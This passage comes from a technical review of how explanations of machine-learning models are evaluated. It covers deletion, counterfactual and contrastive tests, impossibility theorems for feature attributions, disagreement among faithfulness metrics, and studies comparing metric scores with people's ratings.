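"What if?" questions are in one respect easier to test on open-ended text, because an edited prompt is an ordinary input. The evaluator doesn't have to fill a removed region with grey or blur, as with images, and the model's new answer shows whether the edit worked. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' agent costs about $1 to $2 in computing.

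Choosing the edits is difficult. Mayne and colleagues could measure excess distance only because their datasets were small enough to test every row, and nobody can test all possible rewordings of a letter. Precision also depends on which changed questions the evaluator generates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their generator probably misses many relevant ones and suggest that users and developers choose the questions they care about, but scores based on different sets of questions can't be compared directly.

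Open-ended output makes it harder to evaluate answers to "Why P, rather than Q?". When P and the foil, Q, are single words, each has a logit, and an evaluator can measure the difference. The evaluator may not need to test every foil either. Yin and Neubig compared the explanations for 10,000 foils and found that similar foils fell into groups. For example, much the same evidence explained why a model predicted "he" rather than "she", "her" or "herself". An evaluator could therefore test one foil from each group. Whole answers are harder to use as foils because two summaries can use different words and still reflect the same decision.

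Chen and colleagues propose a test for future work to avoid this problem. A reader would see the model's real output among several fakes and use the explanation to pick it out. If the explanation is that the model's summaries always mention names, the fakes should contain none. This would be a contrastive test, but its difficulty would depend on how the fakes are written, just as the difficulty of image tests depends on the choice of foil.

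Karvonen and colleagues' experiments work on whole responses without naming a foil, which limits what they can test. In one experiment, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused a model to turn a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the phrase was replaced with "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. An edit that produced a ghost story would have counted as an equal success, because it would have reduced the frequency of the original behaviour just as much. But it wouldn't explain why the model had written a story of decline rather than a comedy.

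## Why a score for one question does not carry over to another

In most tests of explanations, an evaluator alters an input, runs the model again and checks the result against what the explanation implies. Evaluators differ in what they alter, which output they read, what they compare it with and what result they count as success. An explanation can therefore pass one test and fail another, even if the model and the image stay the same.

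### Four choices behind every test

The table gives the usual choices for each kind of explanation.

| Choice | Correlation: "Why P?" | Counterfactual: "What if?" | Contrastive: "Why P, rather than Q?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to alter | The features ranked highest for P | Everything the explanation changes, often several features at once | The features ranked highest for P over Q |
| Which output to read | P's score | The label | The scores of P and Q |
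| What to compare it with | P's score on the intact input | The label the user asked for | Q's score on the same altered input |
| What counts as success | P's score falls fast | The label changes as requested, after a small and realistic change | The gap between P and Q closes fast |

Changing only which output the evaluator measures can reverse a result. On the bird classifier, the body-first ranking scores better under deletion if the evaluator measures the spoonbill's logit, but the bill-and-neck-first ranking scores better if the evaluator measures the gap between the spoonbill's and flamingo's logits. For each ranking, both tests remove the same parts in the same order.

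The criterion for success matters too. Both rankings change the label after two removals, but only the bill-and-neck-first ranking changes it to "flamingo".

An explanation can also compare the input with another input. A feature attribution usually measures how much a feature moves the output away from its value at some reference. So far the reference for the bird has been a picture with no parts, and the contributions to the spoonbill's logit were 3 for the body, 1 for the bill and 1 for the neck. The reference could instead be a typical flamingo, in which this classifier detects a body but no bill or neck. The body's contribution is then 0, because swapping the spoonbill's body for the flamingo's does not change the logit, while the bill and the neck still contribute 1 each.

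Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list "Compared to what?", the choice of reference, among five assumptions that determine an attribution, and want researchers to report all five. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) computes SHAP attributions with a set of counterfactuals as the reference. On three datasets, these attributions were a better guide to useful changes than existing ones, but they still needed extra information about the direction in which to change each feature.

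### The bird classifier's answers side by side

The first three rows below show how much each part contributes to the spoonbill's logit, or to its lead over another class, relative to the empty picture. The last two show the smallest set of parts whose removal produces the label.

| Question | Body | Bill | Neck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why spoonbill? | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Why spoonbill, rather than fox? | 3 | 1 | 1 |
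| Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo? | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| What would make it a flamingo? | keep | remove | remove |
| What would make it a fox? | remove | remove one of these | remove one of these |

The body ranks first for "Why spoonbill?" but contributes nothing to "rather than flamingo". The order reverses because the question changed, not because of the attribution method. Each logit is a simple sum, so removing a part changes the logit or the lead by exactly the amount in the table, whichever other parts are present.

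When the foil is the fox, the order stays the same because no part affects the fox's logit, so a good score for "Why spoonbill?" does carry over. But an evaluator can know this only by checking how the parts affect the foil's logit, which a test of "Why spoonbill?" does not include.

Testing each class's map separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the body contributes 3 to both the spoonbill's logit and the flamingo's, but a method overstates the first contribution by 40%, at 4.2, and understates the second by 40%, at 1.8. It gets the bill and the neck right. Both maps still rank the parts correctly, so both get the best possible deletion score. Subtracting the flamingo's map from the spoonbill's gives 2.4 for the body and 2 each for the bill and the neck. The body now ranks first even though it contributes equally to both classes, which is the worst possible ranking for the contrastive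 question. Subtraction removes what the two classes have in common but can leave the errors, so the risk is greatest for similar classes, which people have most reason to contrast.

A good contrastive answer doesn't guarantee a counterfactual either, because it explains the gap between two classes, while the label depends on the logits of all of them. The bill and the neck account for the spoonbill's lead over the flamingo, and removing both produces the label "flamingo". But suppose the fox's logit were 4.5 instead of 1.5. The classifier would still label the intact bird "spoonbill", and the contrastive row for the flamingo would be unchanged. Removing the bill and the neck, however, would give logits of 3 for the spoonbill, 4 for the flamingo and 4.5 for the fox, so the label would be "fox".

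### An impossibility theorem for attributions

In nonlinear models, an attribution can also fail to answer "What if?" about the same class. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) proves this for attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

An attribution method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input x and its average output over the reference inputs r:

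Σ A_j = f(x) − average of f(r), summing over all features j.

Linearity means that attributions add up when models do. If the model is a sum of functions g_j that each depend on one feature, then each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. For such a model, the two properties together give

A_j = g_j(x_j) − average of g_j(r_j).

The attribution thus depends on the function's value at the input and its average over the references, but not on how the function behaves close to the input. Someone who wants to change the result needs to know that local behavior.

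In this made-up example, two loan models each calculate a score by adding up one function per feature. The applicant earns £30,000 and the reference applicant earns £50,000. The table shows what income contributes to each model's score.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 1 | 1 |
| £35,000 | 2 | 0 |
| £50,000 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, income gets an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1. A deletion test would confirm this attribution, because replacing the applicant's income with the reference income lowers the score by 1 in both models. But raising the applicant's income to £35,000 would improve the score in model A and worsen it in model B.

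Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a hypothesis test. One hypothesis might be that the score rises as income grows from £30,000 to £35,000, and the other that it falls. A user sees the attributions and decides between the hypotheses by any rule, which may include tossing a coin. Call the chance of answering "rises" when that is true the sensitivity, and the chance of answering "falls" when that is true the specificity. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

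sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which already add up to 1. So in the worst case, no way of reading the attributions does better than guessing.

The proof requires two models, such as A and B, that have identical attributions but for which opposite hypotheses are true. Any rule that uses only the attributions must output "rises" with the same probability q for both models. Its sensitivity is therefore at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q.

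Such pairs exist under two conditions. The model class must contain models that behave differently near the input but offset that difference further away, as the class of piecewise linear functions does. The references must also include inputs outside the neighbourhood, where the difference can be offset. Neural networks easily meet the first condition.

The result applies to finding useful changes, as in the loan example, and to detecting spurious features, which a model shouldn't rely on. Suppose a network's response to the colour of the sea behind an albatross equals its average response over the reference pictures. The sea then gets an attribution of zero, even if a slightly different shade would change the label. A feature can also get a large attribution even though small changes to it have no effect.

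The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like models A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets and concluded that, once the task is clearly defined, running the model on many altered inputs can outperform more complex attribution methods. For the loan applicant, this means entering a few higher incomes and reading the scores.

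In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) turn such queries into a measure for lending. US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and many take them from the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. (LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input.) In one of their examples, the applicant either couldn't change or wouldn't have been approved by changing each of SHAP's top four features. Two other features, monthly income and multiple credit lines, could have changed the decision.

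Cheon and colleagues' responsiveness score is the share of permitted changes to one feature that lead to approval. A made-up applicant is 24, has three loans and no guarantor. The applicant could reduce the loans to two, one or zero, and two of these three changes lead to approval, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1, while age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. The score is a direct answer to "What if?", but only for one feature at a time. All three parts of the bird would score 0, since removing any one of them doesn't change the label. Cheon and colleagues note that zeros for every feature can mean either that nothing would change the prediction or that only a joint change would.

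### Which models and methods escape

The theorem does not apply to linear models. If the income function were a straight line, an attribution of 1 relative to an income £20,000 higher would mean that the score falls by 0.05 for every extra £1,000, both near the applicant's income and far from it. The bird classifier is linear, so the theorem doesn't explain its reversal, which comes from the second class.

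Methods that lack completeness or linearity may also avoid this failure. A plain gradient isn't complete, but it gives the slope at the input, which would distinguish model A from model B if their functions were straight between £30,000 and £35,000. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive and keeps linearity, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover its method, though this doesn't prove that the method succeeds where the others fail.

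In a later paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) report a result that is less encouraging for the alternatives. To study how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be, they compare all the functions that fit the model's prediction at one input with the subset that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the subset is less complex, where a set's complexity is how well its functions can fit random noise.

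By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general. Counterfactuals become informative if the model's output can change only so fast, and SHAP becomes informative if the trees are shallow. Developers could also make gradient explanations informative by guaranteeing that they hold throughout a region around the input.

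This standard is demanding because it concerns the whole model. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan has a true and useful answer, even without knowing the rest of the model. But the result limits what an auditor can infer from the same answer about other applicants.

### A useful direction or a stable one

Two metrics can each be reasonable and still be incompatible. One might require an explanation to point towards a change that would help the user, while another might require robustness, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no attribution method can meet both requirements.

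A method is recourse sensitive if its attribution points towards a sufficiently good result whenever the user can reach one. The size of the attribution doesn't matter, and any direction that works is acceptable. Robustness here means continuity, so the attribution must not jump as the input changes gradually.

The function f(x) = x² is enough to show the conflict. Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. Moving left by 2 raises the output by

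(x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x,

which is at least 1 if x is 0.75 or less. By symmetry, moving right works if x is −0.75 or more. Below −0.75 only a move to the left works, so the attribution must be negative there. Above 0.75 it must be positive. A continuous attribution has to pass through zero somewhere in between, and a zero points in no direction, although the user could have succeeded by moving either way.

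Fokkema and colleagues generalise this argument. Under mild conditions, for any measure of what the user gains from a change in the model's output, there is a continuous model for which every attribution method fails one of the two requirements.

One practical example comes from van Erven's attempts to upload a photograph for a Dutch railway card. A made-up classifier accepts a picture if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. When both are equally bright, the picture is at the bottom of the x² curve, and the user could get it accepted by making the background darker. For one such picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a value of zero, and SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative value. LIME, given the division of pixels into person and background, gave every pixel a large positive value. None of these maps helps the user, because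 making the whole picture brighter or darker doesn't change the contrast.

Counterfactual explanations that find the nearest successful change are always recourse sensitive, so they can't be robust on models such as one that rejects everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside it. Two people just to the left and right of the centre are almost identical, but their nearest successful changes are in opposite directions.

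This affects how to interpret the stability scores that Sokol and colleagues, for example, report for counterfactuals. If a method always gives people a change that works, a low stability score may result from the model's shape, and another method may score higher by giving some people useless advice. Fokkema and colleagues would put useful advice ahead of stability when the aim is to help people change a decision.

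The conflict disappears for models whose accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. The nearest accepted input then changes gradually as the person's data change. Giving people all the useful directions as a set also avoids the conflict, because both people near the centre of the circle would get much the same set. But an evaluator would need a new stability metric that compares sets of directions.

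*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) finds a related conflict between faithfulness and consistency across models. If two features are strongly correlated and equally useful, two models can have the same error but differ in which feature they rely on more. Faithful rankings of the features must then differ too, and in the paper's simulations the order flipped about half the time. A metric that gives higher scores when the ranking stays the same across retrained models would penalise these faithful rankings.

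### Necessity and sufficiency as a common scale

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, take a more optimistic view. They argue that two measures, necessity and sufficiency, can put attributions and counterfactuals on a common scale:

necessity = Pr(the output changes | the feature changes and the others stay the same)

sufficiency = Pr(the output stays the same | the feature stays the same and the others change).

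In their view, a good explanation needs both necessity and sufficiency, but counterfactual methods look for features with high necessity, while LIME and SHAP are closer to measuring sufficiency.

They illustrate the difference with a model that answers "yes" if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, where both features lie between 0 and 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the sum is 0.55, so the answer is "yes". LIME and SHAP give x₁ much more importance because its coefficient is larger. But lowering x₂ alone to 0.49 changes the answer, so a counterfactual may change either feature. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, x₁ has a necessity of 0.89 and a sufficiency of 0.5, while x₂ has a necessity of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 0.11. Both measures rank x₁ first, but x₂ matters more for changing the answer than its small coefficient suggests.

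Mothilal and colleagues measured necessity on real data by searching for counterfactuals while changing only one of the features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest. They used two search methods, Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE, which looks for a diverse set of changes. Necessity was the share of the requested counterfactuals that the search found. For sufficiency, they held the feature fixed, let the others change and measured how much the success rate fell. They used 200 test cases from each of three datasets on income and credit.

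On the German credit data, which have 20 features, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and their necessity was often below 30%. Changing the other 17 together almost always produced the requested counterfactuals, though this compares 17 features with one. But even changing all of the top three together didn't work for every case when the researchers asked for more than one counterfactual. Higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity, so the rankings contained some information about "What if?" questions.

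Sufficiency was near zero for the top features on two of the datasets. On the third, from the lender LendingClub, DiCE gave a sufficiency below 20% even for the loan grade, which dominated the predictions. The method of Wachter and colleagues gave higher figures there when the researchers asked for more than one counterfactual, because it often failed to find several different ones. The low figures partly reflect how the researchers measured sufficiency. Sufficiency is defined as how often the output stays the same, but the search only has to find cases in which it changes. In the two-feature model, x₁ has a sufficiency of 0.5 by this definition. A search that holds x₁ fixed can still change the output by lowering x₂, so the measured sufficiency would be 0.

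The measured necessity also depends on how many counterfactuals the researchers request, because they counted only distinct ones. A yes-or-no feature has just one other value, so if they request eight counterfactuals, changing that feature alone can supply at most one, even if the change flips the prediction every time.

In a fourth dataset, on hospital admissions with 222 features, changing the feature LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the one it ranked first or second. In about 26% of the cases, the third-ranked feature was the severity level a nurse assigned when the patient arrived. LIME's ranking was therefore a poor guide to which single feature could change the prediction.

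*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) develops the common scale further. It proves that, under certain conditions on the counterfactuals, SHAP-type attributions are equivalent to counting how often each feature changes in them. In the bird classifier example, the only counterfactual for "flamingo" changes the bill and the neck. Using that altered bird as the reference gives contributions of 1 for each of those features and 0 for the third. The two kinds of explanation agree because both compare the original bird with the same altered one.

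Chowdhury (2023), in slides from AlRegib's research group, turned to necessity and sufficiency because LIME and SHAP disagreed about the same prediction. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* treats necessity and sufficiency as ends of a single axis and finds that an explanation based on only one can miss important features. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* combines them into one number, the probability that a feature is both a necessary and a sufficient cause of the change in the prediction.

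The scale of Mothilal and colleagues doesn't include a named foil. A counterfactual counts if its output differs from the original, and their prediction tasks had only two possible outcomes, so there was only one alternative. With three classes, the scale would not distinguish the ornithologist's question from the fox's. Any two parts of the bird are enough to keep the label "spoonbill", but one is not. Each part therefore has a necessity of 0 and, if all combinations of the other parts are equally likely, a sufficiency of 0.75. The scale rates the body, bill and neck equally, which matches none of the contributions in the side-by-side table.

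The necessity score for a pair of parts can also change when the question includes a foil. Removing the bill and neck changes the label every time, and so does removing the body and bill, so both pairs have a necessity of 1. If an evaluator made "flamingo" the foil and counted only changes to that label, the bill and neck would still score 1, but the body and bill would score 0.

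## Whether the metrics agree with each other and with people

A deletion score and a contrastive score can differ because researchers use them to answer different questions. Two metrics used to answer the same question can also differ, in which case at least one may not measure what researchers use it to measure. Researchers can investigate this in three ways.

Researchers can test a metric on a model whose reasoning they already know. In the bird classifier, the body contributes 3 to the spoonbill's logit and the other parts 1 each, so a metric for "Why spoonbill?" should give its best score to a map that ranks the body first. Nobody knows a real network's reasoning this precisely, so researchers train networks to rely on a known feature, for example by using pictures in which a painted patch determines the label.

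Researchers can also compare metrics with each other. If several faithfulness metrics rank the same explanations in the same order, they are more likely to be measuring the same property. But metrics can also agree because they share a flaw. For example, ROAR and ROAD both wrongly gave better scores to blurred heat maps.

Finally, researchers can compare the scores with how much people like the explanations, how well people predict the model's output from them, and whether they help people make better decisions. These three measures may not agree with each other.

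The metrics for the three kinds of explanation have had very different amounts of testing.

| Test of the metric | Correlation | Counterfactual | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Several benchmarks | Digits with dots that mark the label; datasets small enough to search completely | Apparently none on a network with known reasons |
| Other metrics | Large comparisons | Small comparisons | One small comparison |
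| People | Localisation scores against people's accuracy | Seven metrics against people's ratings | Studies of the explanations, but not of the metrics |

### Five faithfulness metrics on the same heat maps

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, compared five metrics for correlation explanations. For images, they used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and nine networks.

- Deletion drop removes the highest-ranked features first and averages the fall in the class probability.
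- Curve gap also removes the features in the opposite order and takes the area between the two curves.
- Infidelity changes the input at random, uses the attributions to predict the change in the output, and takes the squared error.
- Consensus explains the same picture on several networks, averages the maps and measures how closely one network's map resembles the average.
- Planted patch retrains the network on pictures in which painted patches determine the label, then checks whether the map marks the patch.

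They then correlated the scores across combinations of network and explanation method. Low infidelity is good, so the table reverses its sign to make a positive correlation always mean agreement.

| | Curve gap | Infidelity | Consensus | Planted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion drop | 0.29 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| Curve gap | | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Infidelity | | | 0.59 | −0.17 |
| Consensus | | | | −0.08 |

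Curve gap, infidelity and consensus agree moderately with each other, and Li and colleagues suggest that these three metrics could replace one another. Deletion drop is almost unrelated to infidelity and consensus, and only weakly related to curve gap, even though curve gap includes it.

The results for one 50-layer network suggest why. A random ranking of the pixels had a deletion drop of 0.599, compared with 0.628 for Grad-CAM and 0.709 for Integrated Gradients. Removing pixels in almost any order ruins the picture, so most of the drop does not depend on the explanation. Curve gap subtracts this effect, because a random ranking does about equally well in both directions. The random ranking had a curve gap of 0.008, compared with 0.424 for Grad-CAM and 0.377 for Integrated Gradients. The two metrics also put Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients in opposite orders.

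The low correlations with the planted-patch test are harder to interpret. On the same network, all three real explanation methods scored between 0.998 and 1.000 on this test, while random rankings scored below 0.08. The test separates good maps from useless ones, but it scores the good ones almost identically, which leaves little variation for another metric to match. It also requires a retrained network, so these correlations compare explanations of two different networks.

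Correlations that pool several networks can also mislead, because some of the variation comes from the networks rather than the explanation methods. Infidelity, for instance, varied enormously between methods on one of the nine networks. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a new metric that builds a predictor from the explanations had a correlation of 0.628 with an established metric, faithfulness correlation, overall, but 0.452 within a single dataset, model and data split. The second figure is more relevant to someone choosing an explanation method, because they already have a model.

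### Larger comparisons

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, tested 17 heat-map methods with 20 metrics on photographs, medical volumes and three-dimensional point clouds. They asked whether metrics meant to measure the same property, such as faithfulness, gave a method similar ranks, and used a statistical test to compare the spread of those ranks with that of random ranks. For images, the metrics agreed better than chance in a large majority of cases on three methods, all versions of SHAP. On four others, including Score-CAM, they did so in only about 27% of cases. Random ranks would pass this test about 10% of the time, so the ranks of these four methods depend largely on the choice of metric.

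The three complexity metrics agreed most closely in the study, ranking the methods almost identically, but they were probably all wrong in the same way. They should reward simple, concentrated maps, yet they rated Grad-CAM and its relatives as more complex than methods whose maps look noisier and more scattered. Klein and colleagues explain that all three metrics treat every pixel separately, so a compact patch counts as complex because it contains many important pixels, while a few scattered dots count as simple.

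More recent results are somewhat better for faithfulness metrics. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explanation methods on models that read documents by combining text, layout and images. They used 17 metrics and found that several of those for faithfulness and complexity agreed moderately to strongly, but they judged infidelity and monotonicity unreliable. Infidelity had been among the metrics that agreed best in *M4*, but Saifullah and colleagues used a different version of it, with a noisy baseline, so readers can't tell from the metric's name alone whether to trust the score.

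Agreement can also be circular, when a metric works much like the method it scores. Occlusion, which scored highest for faithfulness in *DocXEval*, hides one part of the input at a time and records how the output changes. Many faithfulness metrics do nearly the same thing. Li and colleagues noticed a similar overlap between LIME and two of their metrics, although LIME also did well on the others.

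A metric's results also depend on its settings. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with examples and theory, that rankings by deletion and insertion are highly sensitive to what replaces the removed features. Sarpong and Commey describe an earlier study by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that one metric ranked highest often came last on another, and some metrics depended strongly on settings their inventors had not documented. Most publications leave out how a metric relates to others. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form on which a metric's inventor would report its assumptions, stability and correlation with related metrics.

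### Opposite rankings without a mistake

Metrics can disagree even when nobody has made an error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three common criteria, infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to explanations that simply mark some features as important. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the class probability when the evaluator removes the marked features, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the evaluator keeps only those features, so lower is better.

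The bird classifier alone can produce such a reversal. Suppose one explanation of "spoonbill" marks only the body and another marks only the bill.

| Marked part | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Bill | 0.24 | 0.59 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both calculated correctly here, but they rank the body and the bill differently. Removing the body lowers the classifier's score more than removing the bill does, so the body ranks higher on comprehensiveness. But the classifier scores a body on its own as more like a flamingo, so the bill ranks higher on sufficiency.

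Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete specification, because an evaluator still has to decide what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs test that claim, and how to combine the results. They argue that these decisions should be guided by how the explanation will be used. In a case study of the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants, the form of the notices and the rules for them justified some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure but left others open.

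A low correlation between two metrics therefore doesn't prove that either is defective, but this reasoning doesn't excuse every disagreement. If two deletion scores differ only because one evaluator replaced deleted pixels with grey and the other blurred them, the difference is unlikely to reflect anything the explanation was meant to show about the model.

### Planted answers

Tests with a known answer avoid this problem because they don't need a second metric to check the first. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) released a suite of artificial datasets for comparing attribution methods. *XAI-TRIS* (2024) did the same for images, using linear and non-linear problems to measure how often methods mark pixels that don't matter. *XAI-Units* (2025) is modeled on unit tests in software engineering, where each small test has one right result.

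These benchmarks mainly test explanation methods. To test a metric, the evaluator must also check whether its ranking matches the known one. Hooker and colleagues did this for retraining with 16 artificial features, and Zheng and colleagues did it by adding measured amounts of noise to heat maps, which exposed ROAR's reversed rankings. For text models, Chan and colleagues measured diagnosticity, which is how reliably a metric scores real explanations above random ones. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), sufficiency and comprehensiveness had higher diagnosticity than the other metrics. However, a metric can reject random explanations and still be unable to tell a good one from a mediocre one.

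A planted answer may also be incomplete. In *M4*, a patch reverses the label that a picture would otherwise have. A network that learns this rule needs the patch, but it may also need to recognise the original object to determine which label to reverse. A faithful map would then mark both, and the metric would penalise it for marking the object.

For counterfactuals, the digits labelled by planted dots in the corner provide a known answer, and Mayne and colleagues' small datasets provide one for the size of a change. Contrastive metrics lack an equivalent, because the answer keys for bird parts and grammar don't record what the model uses. A network that can separate two classes only by a planted mark would provide a known answer. The pictures could also include planted features that both classes share, which a good contrastive map should leave out.

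### Heat maps and the people who read them

A heat map can score well and still be of little use to the person looking at it. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) compared three localisation scores with the accuracy of people who used the network's heat maps to help them classify images. It used 150 images from each dataset that the network had classified correctly. The highest correlations for the three scores were 0.22, 0.15 and 0.21, all for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. Even the best score therefore accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. The comparison doesn't cover images the network got wrong, where a heat map might be most useful, or metrics such as deletion that test the network itself.

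Asking people which map they prefer is easier, but Stefanowski describes how much the answer depends on the survey's design. In a master's project by Zofia Frackowiak, 148 people looked at photographs of animals with up to six unlabelled explanations each and picked at most two as the best. Maps from ProtoPNet, which uses typical image parts, received 1,045 points. ACE, which searches for recurring visual concepts, received 763, and RISE received 643.

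A pilot study led to two changes in the survey. The original plan allowed for other kinds of images, but after comments from the pilot participants, the survey used ten well-known animals, whose body parts most people can recognise. The three programs also drew their maps in very different styles, which confused the participants, so Frackowiak redrew them all in one style. People might otherwise have been choosing between drawing styles, but the redrawing means the result doesn't show how people would react to the maps the programs actually produce.

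The result also depended on the animals. ProtoPNet won most clearly on zebras, pandas and tigers, but ACE won on bison and nearly tied on elephants, so a survey with different animals could have had a different winner. Participants who had used explanation methods before tended to prefer ProtoPNet, and those who hadn't tended to prefer ACE. The survey also asked which body parts people expected to matter, and some of these expectations correlated strongly with their choices. For example, people who expected a tiger's stripes to matter tended to choose ProtoPNet, and people who expected an elephant's trunk to matter tended to choose ACE. Participants apparently preferred maps that marked what they would have looked at themselves. The ranking therefore measures plausibility, which Dembinsky and colleagues point out need not correlate with faithfulness.

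### Seven counterfactual metrics and 167 people

The most direct test of counterfactual metrics against people's judgments is *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers generated counterfactuals, or changed inputs, for models that predict whether a mushroom is edible, which of seven weight categories a person belongs to, and whether a patient has heart disease. They grouped the successful counterfactuals by their scores on seven metrics and sampled from every group to make the selection as varied as possible. This gave 30 for mushrooms, 30 for weight category and 25 for heart disease.

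The study analysed answers from 167 participants recruited online. Each participant saw 12 of the 85 counterfactuals, as tables with the changed features highlighted, and rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Every counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The five ratings rose and fell together, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one overall score.

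Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). This score, which compares distances to the new class and to other classes, accounted for about 9% of the variation in the rating. The correlations for sparsity, proximity, closeness to the training data, diversity, oracle score and completeness were all smaller than 0.1.

The correlations differed by dataset. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64, which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, diversity, trust score and completeness had positive correlations, between 0.37 and 0.52, which they interpret as a preference for fuller explanations. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with any rating. Because the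 correlations for diversity were negative for mushrooms and positive for obesity, no fixed rule such as "more diverse is better" would have worked for both.

The direction of all these results depends on whether the researchers reversed the rating scale before computing the correlations, which the paper doesn't mention. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the published averages use that scale, so lower ratings are better. The researchers' interpretation is right only if they reversed it. Otherwise, people tended to give worse ratings to counterfactuals with higher trust scores. Either way, the correlations would be just as weak, and their direction would still differ between datasets.

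Liedeker and colleagues also tested whether several metrics together could predict the ratings. They tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of prediction model and measured R² on counterfactuals not used in training. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average rating. The best kind of model, a random forest, had a mean R² of −0.474, so it usually did worse than that. In one of the more favourable cases, satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, R² reached 0.33 with three metrics and fell as they added more.

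They conclude that the metrics don't provide complementary information. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because each prediction model had only 20 to 24 counterfactuals to learn from. With so few, extra metrics can make predictions worse even if they contain useful information. The best of 127 combinations will also look better than it is, since some will do well by luck.

The study's size also limits what its correlations can show. Within a single dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was about 0.5 or more. Across all 85 counterfactuals, that threshold falls to about 0.3. It is therefore unlikely that any of the seven metrics is a close substitute for people's ratings in general, but the study can't rule out weak or moderate relationships. Participants also often disagreed with each other, which lowers the highest correlation any metric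 could reach.

The study has other limits. All the counterfactuals came from one search method, which looks for changes close to typical examples of the target class, so the results may not apply to methods that produce very different changes. Every counterfactual shown was valid, so the study couldn't test validity, the measure most closely tied to the model. The raters were members of the public, and doctors might judge the heart disease cases differently. One of the five questions was about the model's prediction rather than the explanation.

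### What people reward in a counterfactual

Even if the usual metrics don't track satisfaction, other qualities of an explanation might. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed CounterEval, a dataset in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals. One told a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Participants rated their satisfaction and seven qualities, including feasibility, completeness, fairness and trust, which here meant the belief that the change would have the promised effect.

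After excluding ten people who failed several quality checks, Domnich and colleagues used a linear model to predict satisfaction from the other seven ratings. The model had an R² of about 0.76, and about 0.72 on scenarios not used to fit it. Each extra point for feasibility or trust was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness and 0.02 for fairness. When they left feasibility and trust out of the model, R² fell to 0.58.

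These predictions are far better than those from the seven computed metrics, but the comparison isn't fair. In CounterEval, the same person gave both the satisfaction rating and the ratings used to predict it. Someone who likes an explanation may rate it higher on every quality, and Domnich and colleagues found that ratings for most of the qualities were correlated. They also didn't vary each quality separately, so the study doesn't establish that making a change more feasible would make people more satisfied.

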